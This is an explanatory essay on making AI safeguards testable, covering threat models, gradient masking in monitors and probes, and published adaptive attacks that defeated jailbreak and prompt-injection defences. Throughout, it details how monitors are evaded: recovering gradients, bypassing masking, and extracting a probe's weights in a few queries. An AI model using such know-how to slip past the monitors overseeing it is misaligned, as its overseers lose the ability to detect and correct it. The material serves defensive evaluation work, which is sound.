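# Designing AI safeguards so that they can be stress-tested

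## What it means for a safeguard to be testable

An AI safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping somebody else cause it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, need safeguards because the same ability can be used for good or bad purposes. A model that can help an engineer find a flaw in a program, for example, can also help a thief find it. Some developers now base the decision to release a model partly on its safeguards, so it matters whether anybody can find out if they work. A safeguard is testable to the extent that trying to defeat it shows whether it works. This depends on the tester's skill and budget, and on how the developer designs the safeguard.

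Refusal training changes the model itself so that it turns down certain requests. A classifier is a separate trained model that scores content, for example on how likely it is to be harmful. Developers run classifiers on the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Anthropic ships its generally released models with such classifiers, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) instead of the text. Classifiers and probes that flag or block content are both monitors. In account-level monitoring, the developer counts a customer's suspicious requests over time and responds with a warning, a suspension or a ban.

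*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards keep a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep that person out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. A developer would normally combine them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses refusal training, classifiers on both requests and answers, identity checks, bans, and cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The company also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has learned of. A jailbreak is universal if it works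 on most harmful requests in a domain.

A red team is a group of people or programs that tries to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. It starts from a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what counts as their success. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about con artists gives it personnel files, and neither test reveals much about the other threat.

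Testers also differ in how much they can see. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or documents, such as a classifier's scores. White-box access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients. A gradient is the direction and rate at which a score changes as the input changes, and a tester can follow it towards a failure. Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge in the same way. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular safeguard it targets.

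### Two explanations for a failed attack

If a red team attacks a safeguard for a month and fails to break it, the result alone does not show whether the safeguard is strong or the test was weak. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the general problem. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because it may have a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. Weak tests are common. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), attacks very often fail only because the tester has made a correctable mistake in applying them.

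Suppose a developer runs 1,000 recorded attacks against a filter, and the filter blocks 990. If future attacks were drawn at random from the same pool, the true failure rate would lie between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who learns which ten attacks got through will use one of those. Even an attacker without that knowledge, whose every new attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 300 attempts.

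An attacker who knows how the filter works can get past it much more often than the recorded attacks did. Suppose it matches phrases that recur in old attacks. Rewording an attack then gets it past the filter nearly every time. A second filter, which detects harmful content however it is worded, might block the same 990 recorded attacks, in which case the developer's test would give identical results for a nearly useless filter and a good one.

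Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this into arithmetic. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

$$\left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n.$$

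The value of a test depends on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, a single failed campaign divides the odds by nine. With both at 0.9, the factor is 1, and no number of failed campaigns changes the odds. (Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula; they are not measurements.) The 1,000 recorded attacks also leave the odds unchanged, because each has the same 1 per cent chance of success against the bad filter as against the good one.

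Published defences have failed in the same way as the phrase-matching filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds.) Using adaptive attacks and a lot of computing power, they raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12. One defence's rate rose from 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks to 96 per cent. Four of the defences were filters whose confidence scores the attackers could read, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that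 a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones.

Some designs leave a tester unable to tell whether attacks are failing because the safeguard is strong. A service might stack several safeguards and return the same short refusal whichever of them fired. It might change its filters overnight without notice, or ban the tester's account on the second day. The tester then collects a long series of failures that would occur whether the safeguard was strong or weak.

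### Five requirements

No single official standard sets out what a safeguard needs for tests of it to be meaningful. CSET finds few established standards for red-teaming of any kind. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for later standards to build on. The UK principles come closer. Under them, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards it plans to use, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and judge whether the evidence and the plan together justify that claim. The principles describe how to evaluate safeguards but mostly leave open how to build one so that the evaluation can succeed.

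A testable safeguard meets five requirements, drawn from the principles, the research literature and developers' accounts of outside testing. It has a precise claim and a threat model, and testers know how it works. Its behaviour is repeatable and gives them a usable signal. Testers can examine its parts separately and switch them off. They also have access to the safeguard and permission to report what they find.

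A safeguard is testable only if the claim made for it is precise enough to be proved wrong. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, a proposed defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The AI Security Institute starts with a usage rule, such as "users may not carry out malicious cyber attacks", and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so, with the attackers and assumptions spelled out. Clymer and colleagues also quantify the attacker, whom they define as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A red team can refute a claim about that novice, but showing that a state laboratory could get through would not refute it, though the finding might still be useful.

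A tester who doesn't know how a safeguard works has to spend time guessing. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 review of defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating their security. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. For testing, it is enough for the tester to know this. The UK principles accept that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everybody involved needs all of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that giving government red teams the company's safeguard designs and a record of known weaknesses helped them focus on promising areas instead of searching blindly.

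A safeguard's behaviour is repeatable if it treats the same input the same way every time. Where a safeguard relies on randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks succeed when the tester holds the randomness fixed. A usable signal changes before the safeguard fails. If a tester rewords a request and the classifier's score drops from 0.97 to 0.80, the filter still blocks the request, but the tester learns that the rewording helped, which two refusals without scores would not have shown. Anthropic let its government testers see classifier scores directly, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company let British testers read the reasoning of its monitor models. Signals can also mislead testers, as in gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the tester but the failures remain.

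Good maintenance can make safeguard tests hard to repeat. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that updates its safeguards daily, so last week's test result describes a system that no longer exists. They propose testing a stand-in that resembles the deployed safeguards, arguing separately that the stand-in is no stronger than the real ones, and measuring the benefit of daily patching on its own. This is workable, but it relies somewhat less on the test and more on the argument.

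A tester who can switch off parts of a system can run a control experiment. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defence and verifying that the attack succeeds there. If it fails there too, the attack is faulty, and its failure against the full system is not evidence that the safeguard works. This control is the most direct way to tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard worked or because the attack was weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have both provided something similar. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, and OpenAI disabled selected protections during testing.

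In practice, bans need to be tested separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a main test without bans, in which the developer tells testers whenever it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks. Together, the results give an estimate of how much effort an attacker would need to get past the whole system. Testing the parts separately is not enough, however. When the British team tested OpenAI's products from end to end, it found configuration faults that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation.

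Outside testers also need access to the safeguard and permission to report what they find. The UK principles recommend that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, and describe publishing the final justification, redacted if necessary, as valuable. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the final version kept a requirement for independent external evaluation, though dropping it had been discussed earlier. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute examined how far disclosure practices from cybersecurity could apply to AI safeguards. Permission to report matters for the same reason as the other requirements. Without it, the public record is the same whether a red team found ten failures or none.

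### Testability and robustness

Testability is how much anyone can learn about a safeguard's robustness, which is how well it holds against the attackers in its threat model. The phrase-matching filter could meet all five requirements, with a stated claim, published code, a frozen version, visible scores, an off switch and an open invitation to report, and attackers could still get past it by rewording. But its developer would hear about the weakness within days, from a tester.

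Meeting the five requirements doesn't make a safeguard strong, and a safeguard that fails all of them may still work perfectly well. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Perhaps it was good enough for that account, or nobody tried to guess it. A safeguard with a secret mechanism and a clean record may likewise be strong without anyone, including its developer, having good grounds to say so. Herley also warns against claiming that any protective measure is necessary for security, because no observation could refute that claim.

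Good testing conditions can make a safeguard look weaker than it is in use. When the British team tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, the banning system was turned off and the team could read the monitors' reasoning. A real attacker could not count on either advantage, and OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching some of the failures the team found. Late in the work, after repeated rounds of fixes, a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system still existed. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that an outsider would probably have been banned first.

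## Monitors that testers can attack directly

A tester who can read a monitor's score can search for its failures instead of guessing at them. The search works best when the monitor is differentiable, meaning that a small change to the input produces a small, proportionate change in the score. The tester can then compute a single gradient to find how slightly changing each number in the input would affect the score. Trial and error would take a separate trial for each number, and there are often thousands.

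The tester starts from an input that the monitor blocks, computes the gradient of the monitor's score, and changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The tester then repeats these steps from the new input. If the score falls below the blocking threshold, the tester has found a failure and knows how large a change it took. If the score stops falling before that, the tester still knows how close the search came to the threshold.

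### A worked example

A linear probe is about the simplest monitor there is. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant. Real probes read thousands of activations, but two are enough to show what happens. Let the weights be $w=(3,4)$ and the constant $b=-5$, and suppose that a harmful request produces the activations $x=(3,4)$. The raw score is

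$$s = w\cdot x + b = 9 + 16 - 5 = 20.$$

The probe blocks anything that scores above zero, so the points that score exactly zero form its decision boundary. The gradient of the raw score is $w$ itself, and its length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The score therefore falls by 5 for every unit the tester moves straight towards the boundary, which must be $20/5=4$ units away. Moving 4 units leads to the point $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is zero. No smaller change to the activations would get past this probe, so its true margin is 4 units.

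Many monitors report a probability instead of a raw score. The usual conversion is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. At $s=20$ the probability is within about two billionths of 1. Its gradient is $p(1-p)w$, which still points the right way but is almost zero, because the curve is nearly flat there. Engineers call such a score saturated. A tester who moved by exactly the gradient at each step would need about 19 million steps to reach the boundary. In practice the search may never start, since a program using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the probability to exactly 1 and computes a gradient of exactly zero.

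| What the tester reads | Value at $x$ | Length of the gradient | Result of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 20 | 5 | Boundary found, 4 units away |
| Probability | 0.999999998 | 0.00000001 | No visible progress |
| Block decision | "Block" | 0 | No progress |

All three rows come from the same probe, which has the same weakness 4 units away in each case. A developer who tested it through the probability or the block decision could truthfully report that gradient attacks had failed, without learning anything about the probe.

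High confidence isn't a sign of a large margin either. If the developer multiplies the weights and the constant by ten, the raw score rises to 200 and the probability moves even closer to 1, but the boundary is still $200/50=4$ units away. (The margin also has a limit as a measure of safety. It is a distance between activations, whereas an attacker controls only text, and perhaps no text would produce activations of $(0.6,0.8)$.)

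Preprocessing can remove the gradient from the raw score as well, which can make a probe look better on a gradient test even though the preprocessing has weakened it. Suppose the developer rounds each activation to the nearest whole number before scoring it. A small change to $(3,4)$ now rounds back to $(3,4)$, so the score stays at 20 and the gradient is zero. But the nearest failure is now closer, only about 3.5 units away, because activations just under $(0.5,1.5)$ round to $(0,1)$, which scores $-1$ and gets through.

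Randomness makes the gradient point in the wrong direction but doesn't remove it. If the probe ignores one of its two activations at random on each call, a single gradient is either $(3,0)$ or $(0,4)$. Neither points straight at the boundary, so a tester who computes only one gradient per step takes an indirect path.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Researchers met all of these problems in image classifiers, years before testing language models became common. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Gradient search easily finds such images for an undefended classifier, so it became the standard test for defences, and designers soon published defences that passed it.

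In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, each time within the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen.

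One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier correct on 32.8 per cent of images, and they called an attack covering more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacks against it. Neither result fell below what its designers had claimed. One of these classifiers stayed correct on 47 per cent of attacked images. A rival defence, with a claimed accuracy of 80 per cent, combined adversarial training with a step that encoded each pixel's brightness as a series of binary values. Its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent under an attack that accounted for this encoding. The published figures had therefore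 ranked the worse defence higher, and the extra step had apparently reduced accuracy.

When a step has no useful gradient, the tester can find a smooth function that gives roughly the same output and use it in place of the step to compute the search direction. The tester still uses the real step to compute the score. The direction is slightly wrong, so the search takes more steps, but the errors tend to cancel out. In the rounding example, the tester could leave out the rounding to get the gradient $(3,4)$, move along it, and check each new point against the real, rounded probe. That search finds a failure after about 4.2 units. It isn't the nearest failure, but a tester who relied on the zero gradient might have concluded that there were none.

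When a monitor is randomised, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. The probe that ignores one activation at a time has an average gradient of $(1.5,2)$, which points the same way as $(3,4)$. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against one defence that switched off parts of the network at random.

These results changed how researchers tested defences, but less than one might have hoped. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 newer defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. One defence deliberately destroyed gradients by using a network whose output jumped at the slightest change to the image. Its designers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the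 overall slope by sampling many points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

Another of the 13 was masked by accident, in much the same way as the probe's probability. It combined several networks and squeezed each one's output into the range 0 to 1, and later steps in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the squeezing step and the logarithm after it, and making some routine improvements to the search, cut accuracy from a reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

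Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has since undermined that conclusion by having AI agents attack published image defences without human help. Using models from early 2025, one agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of the real ones, and an agent built on a stronger model broke 21 per cent of the real ones.

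### When the input is text

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can, for example by making a pixel one per cent brighter. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A tester can compute a gradient for those numbers, but adjusting them along the gradient nearly always produces numbers that don't match any token. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens and then choose among them by their actual scores.

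This makes gradients less valuable for text than for images. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods on four open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), with the same limit on computing power for each method. One method, which replaced the gradient with random numbers and relied on the model's output scores, ranked about level with the standard gradient method. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), random guidance did as well as gradient guidance on one model, and sometimes better. Gradients still have some value, since the best method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison was a version of the random one with real gradients put back, which ranked about two places higher. But these results suggest that someone testing a text monitor loses more by giving up raw scores than by giving up gradients.

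Testers can also avoid the problem by attacking the numbers directly, without requiring that they correspond to any text. An outside attacker can't do this to a model behind a web service, so success doesn't prove that the service is vulnerable. Such attacks are useful mainly for checking claims of robustness. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) re-examined a defence that interrupts a language model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Its designers had reported that these attacks succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time on one model and 9.6 per cent on another. Three small changes to the attack raised both figures to 100 per cent.

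Smaller differences in the settings can also change which defence looks better. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) ran this kind of attack on several defences in six configurations. In one configuration, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time against the circuit-breaker defence and 20 per cent against another defence, RepBend. In another configuration, the figures were 12 per cent and 2 per cent.

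A monitor may also be a large language model that reads a policy and a message, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. Each token of that reasoning is a discrete choice, often a random one. A slight change to the message may leave the reasoning the same or change it completely, so the verdict doesn't vary smoothly with the input. The tester can recover a partial smooth signal by holding the reasoning text fixed and measuring how much more likely the model is to answer "unsafe" than "safe" at the end. This measurement applies only to that reasoning, and the monitor may reason differently when it actually runs.

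Gradient attacks can still work on monitors that reason, however. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight reasoning monitor from OpenAI, with full white-box access. They first ran 33 existing attack methods, the best of which got 47.5 per cent of 40 harmful requests past the monitor. Then they had an AI agent design new methods over 100 rounds of trial and error. Two separate runs produced methods that succeeded 75 and 80 per cent of the time, with the same computing budget for each attack. A developer who tried only the published methods would have greatly underestimated the failure rate, even with white-box access.

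### Why language models are harder to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that adversarial problems, already hard for image models, are even harder for language models. (The 2026 conference version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.) Image researchers had a clear definition of a successful attack, which was a wrong label, and a limit on the attacker, typically a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel. Many of them still got their evaluations wrong.

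Language models offer neither. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so a tester can't compute its gradient and has to optimise something else, such as the probability that the model's answer opens with an agreeable phrase. But an answer can open that way and still be useless to a criminal. Testers therefore often use another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Judges count harmless answers as successes, and an attack can fool the judge along with the safeguard. If the safeguard is a filter that resembles the judge, it will score almost perfectly whether or not it works.

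The attack also has no natural limit, because any text of any length might draw out harmful content, and an attacker who holds the weights can retrain the model. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues add that automated search on text is often little better than random search, and that people still find the strongest attacks. The evidence they cite for this is from 2024, before agents began designing the search methods.

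Rando and colleagues also consider the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because certain outputs are never acceptable, whereas an image classifier must keep using all of its labels. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never produce. They have more sympathy for the view that layers of imperfect protection may reduce the risk enough. They accept that such layers have protected users, but object that the resulting systems are too complex and opaque for anyone to test properly.

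A monitor with a numerical score avoids part of this trouble, because a tester can see whether an input scored below the threshold without needing a judge. The tester still has to check that the input is harmful, since the easiest way to lower a harm score is to remove the harm. Even so, the monitor is a better-defined target than the model behind it, and a developer can make it even better defined.

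### What a tester can use instead of gradients

Raw scores are the most useful substitute. With the linear probe, raising the first activation by 0.1 increases the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 increases it by 0.4. Those two comparisons reveal the gradient $(3,4)$ without access to the probe's workings. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this works even if the developer rounds the scores, provided the rounding is fine enough. But it also matters which number the developer rounds. If the probe reports its probability to four decimal places, the output stays at 1.0000 until the tester has covered just over half the distance to the boundary.

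This matters because saturated scores seem to be common among the language models that developers use as monitors. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes such guard models as overconfident and attributes this to a training method that rewards them for picking out the most telling fragment of a text. Training the guard to reconstruct the whole text instead brought its stated confidence closer to its actual rate of correct answers. But a developer can help a tester without retraining the guard, because the guard already computes a score before converting it to a probability. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a guard that takes its numerical score from the model's raw outputs, and the evaluation includes a gradient-free search aimed at the guard itself.

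Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, lets the tester repeat a call exactly. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied was so erratic that it misclassified 5 to 10 per cent of unaltered images of handwritten digits. Each of their attacks on it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. With the seed fixed, the rate rose to 100 per cent and the classifier's normal accuracy stayed the same, so the earlier failures had been due to chance. Other parts that change during testing also need to be held constant. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) traced one inflated result to internal statistics that kept changing while the attack ran; a corrected test lowered accuracy from about 60 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

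Searching without gradients takes many more queries, so each query has to be fast. The attack on the network whose output jumps used 20,000 samples at each of 100 steps, or 2 million evaluations per image. This is routine on a local machine. Through a web service that answers one query per second, it would take 23 days per image, assuming the service did not suspend the account.

For that reason a tester does best with a separate testing copy of the monitor, which needs to have the same weights as the deployed one. Tramèr and colleagues note that two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random values, and attacks on one often fail on the other. In their experience, even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A tester who worked on a similar monitor would miss many of the deployed monitor's failures.

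### Design choices and their costs

The simplest option for a developer is to give testers the raw score, before any squashing, rounding or thresholding. If several monitors contribute to a decision, each one's score should be available separately. The combined systems in the 2020 study were especially prone to faulty tests, and attacking one component was sometimes enough to defeat the whole system. Providing the scores takes little computing power, but somebody has to build and secure the interface.

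Keeping the whole path from input to score differentiable would be a bigger sacrifice, because it would rule out keyword lists, text clean-up and monitors that reason before answering, all of which may catch things that a differentiable classifier misses. Giving them up to make testing easier would not be worthwhile, particularly for text, where gradients add only modestly to what testers learn from raw scores. A developer can keep these steps and either document a differentiable approximation of each or let testers switch them off one at a time. However, a tester who relies on an inaccurate approximation will miss failures. Gradients are easier to provide for probes, because their inputs, the model's activations, are already continuous numbers, but the tester must still find text that produces the desired activations.

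Fixing seeds and freezing versions takes some storage and discipline, and someone must also show that results for a frozen copy apply to the live monitor. Each query takes as much compute as running the monitor once, which is very little for a probe and much more for a large model that writes out its reasoning every time.

The more serious objection is that everything that makes a monitor easy to attack in testing would also help a criminal who got hold of the testing interface. If the linear probe's interface accepted activations and returned raw scores, three queries would reveal the whole probe. The scores of $-5$ at $(0,0)$, $-2$ at $(1,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,1)$ give the constant and both weights. A leaked testing copy would be worse, because it is identical to the deployed monitor by design and attacks carry over best between identical models. Panfilov and colleagues see limited potential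 for misuse of their attack methods partly because the methods need gradient access to the target, but that reason would no longer hold if the gradients leaked.

The objection is a good reason to restrict access to the testing interface, but not to build monitors that mask their gradients. An attacker who obtained a masked monitor would need to use a smooth approximation of it or average its gradients over many runs, and both techniques have been public since 2018. Masking would delay that attacker only a little, and the developer would lose the ability to find the failures first.

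Withholding scores and gradients from outsiders protects a monitor better than masking does, but not completely. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks which see only the final decision can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough. Athalye and colleagues would not count that delay as added robustness, even if a defence took ten seconds to break instead of one. This seems right for an image classifier on the attacker's own computer, but it is less convincing for a monitor behind a web service, where each blocked query can count against the attacker's account and the service may ban the attacker before they can make millions of extra queries.

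A developer can therefore give testers the raw scores and withhold them from customers, but must then protect the testers' interface as one more valuable system. If outsiders gain access to it anyway, the developer can train a replacement monitor from a different random initialization, and many of the attacks developed on the old one will stop working. Some would probably still succeed, and the replacement would need to be tested from the beginning.

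## How to tell whether a test was strong enough

A red team that gets every score and gradient it asks for can still run a weak test if it chooses the wrong attacks or stops too early. Researchers who attacked image classifiers developed most of the known checks for these mistakes, and the checks also apply to language models with some changes.

### Adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation uses attacks designed for the specific defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to ask what attacks could defeat their defence, and then to show that every plausible one fails. Running well-known attacks on their default settings isn't enough, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against older defences. The designer has to work out why the new defence might block an existing attack, and then change the attack to overcome this.

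Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner once ran such a test, but only to show that some defences failed even against that attacker, and they later regretted not explaining this purpose.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Yet all 13 of the defences they examined failed against techniques that were already well known. Designers had often borrowed an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence and hadn't reworked it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues therefore blame the way designers tested their defences, not the tools they had.

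Their own method was to read the defence's paper and code, write down guesses about why it might fail, and try the simplest attack that would test each guess. When a simple attack fails, the tester can usually find out why and use that to form the next guess. For a defence with many parts, they looked for the one or two whose failure would make the rest fail.

They also checked the score that each automated search was designed to maximise. Such a score is only useful if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Several designers had chosen scores without this property, so even a perfect search could end with an attack that failed. Nasr and colleagues met a similar problem with a language model. Their automated attacker learned to earn high scores by exploiting a general quirk of such models, so those scores did not measure the strength of the defence. They therefore checked by hand that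 their successful attacks were real.

### Taking the best attack for each case

Suppose a tester has ten harmful requests and two attacks. Attack A gets the first five requests past the safeguard, and attack B gets the other five past. If the tester reports each attack separately, the safeguard appears to block at least half of the requests. But an attacker who can try both attacks on each request can get all ten through.

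Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each case before averaging. Let $r(a,x)$ be 1 if the safeguard withstands attack $a$ on case $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ cases, the two ways of counting are

$$\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x r(a,x) = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a r(a,x) = 0.$$

The second figure cannot be higher than the first. Carlini and colleagues say that the two are often close because the strongest attack beats nearly everything that the others beat.

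Counting this way can also settle comparisons that otherwise look like a draw. One configuration of an attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time against circuit breakers and 20 per cent against RepBend, while another succeeded 12 per cent of the time against circuit breakers and 2 per cent against RepBend. If both configurations used the same requests, an attacker who tried both would succeed on 12 to 14 per cent of them against circuit breakers and 20 to 22 per cent against RepBend, so circuit breakers did better against these two configurations.

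The right count still depends on the threat model. Neither A nor B is a universal jailbreak, so the safeguard would pass a test that looked only for universal ones. That result would be fair for an attacker who needed a single method for everything, but badly misleading for one who wanted only one answer and had time to try both A and B.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language-model defences in October 2025. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user.

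The 12 defenses fall into four types. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add to the model's instructions or rearrange them. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

The researchers chose an attacker to suit each defence: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or people. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, they gave the attacking model each paper's explanation of how its defence worked. These attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it every time.

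The researchers also ran a fixed attack from the benchmark on the defences that protect agents, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives success rates on two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
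| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence at all. A designer who tested a filter that did nothing on that model could have reported a perfect result. (Protect AI's 81 per cent doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker, because the researchers left some tasks out of its rows.)

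On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard kept the adaptive search's success rate well below 90 per cent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided, since Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search budget to undo that reduction, but they didn't test this.

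On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks against the defence MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of MELON, and 95 per cent with full knowledge of its paper and code. In this case, a general search with plenty of feedback accounted for most of the success, and knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

The researchers also held a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who between them beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios where people and the automated search faced the same task, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in about 20 (69 per cent). The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once on each. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the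 search.

The success rate per attempt was much less informative. In the challenge with PromptGuard, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it on five of the six models. This is probably because the two versions drew different people or different amounts of effort, not because PromptGuard made the attacks easier. A success rate per attempt depends on the participants and their effort as much as on the safeguard.

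### Testing the test

Carlini and colleagues list several easy ways to check that an attack on an image classifier works, besides trying it on an undefended model. If the tester lets the attack change the image more, its success rate should rise, and with no limit on the change it should reach 100 per cent, since the attack could then swap in a different picture. Doubling the number of search steps should make no difference; if it does, the search stopped too early. If an attack that uses gradients does worse than one that doesn't, the defence is probably masking the model's gradients. Random guessing should never find failures that the attack missed.

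A tester of language models can run similar checks by raising the number of queries or comparing a sophisticated search with a crude one. But Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because some useless defences would pass every check on it and some of the strongest known defences would fail at least one.

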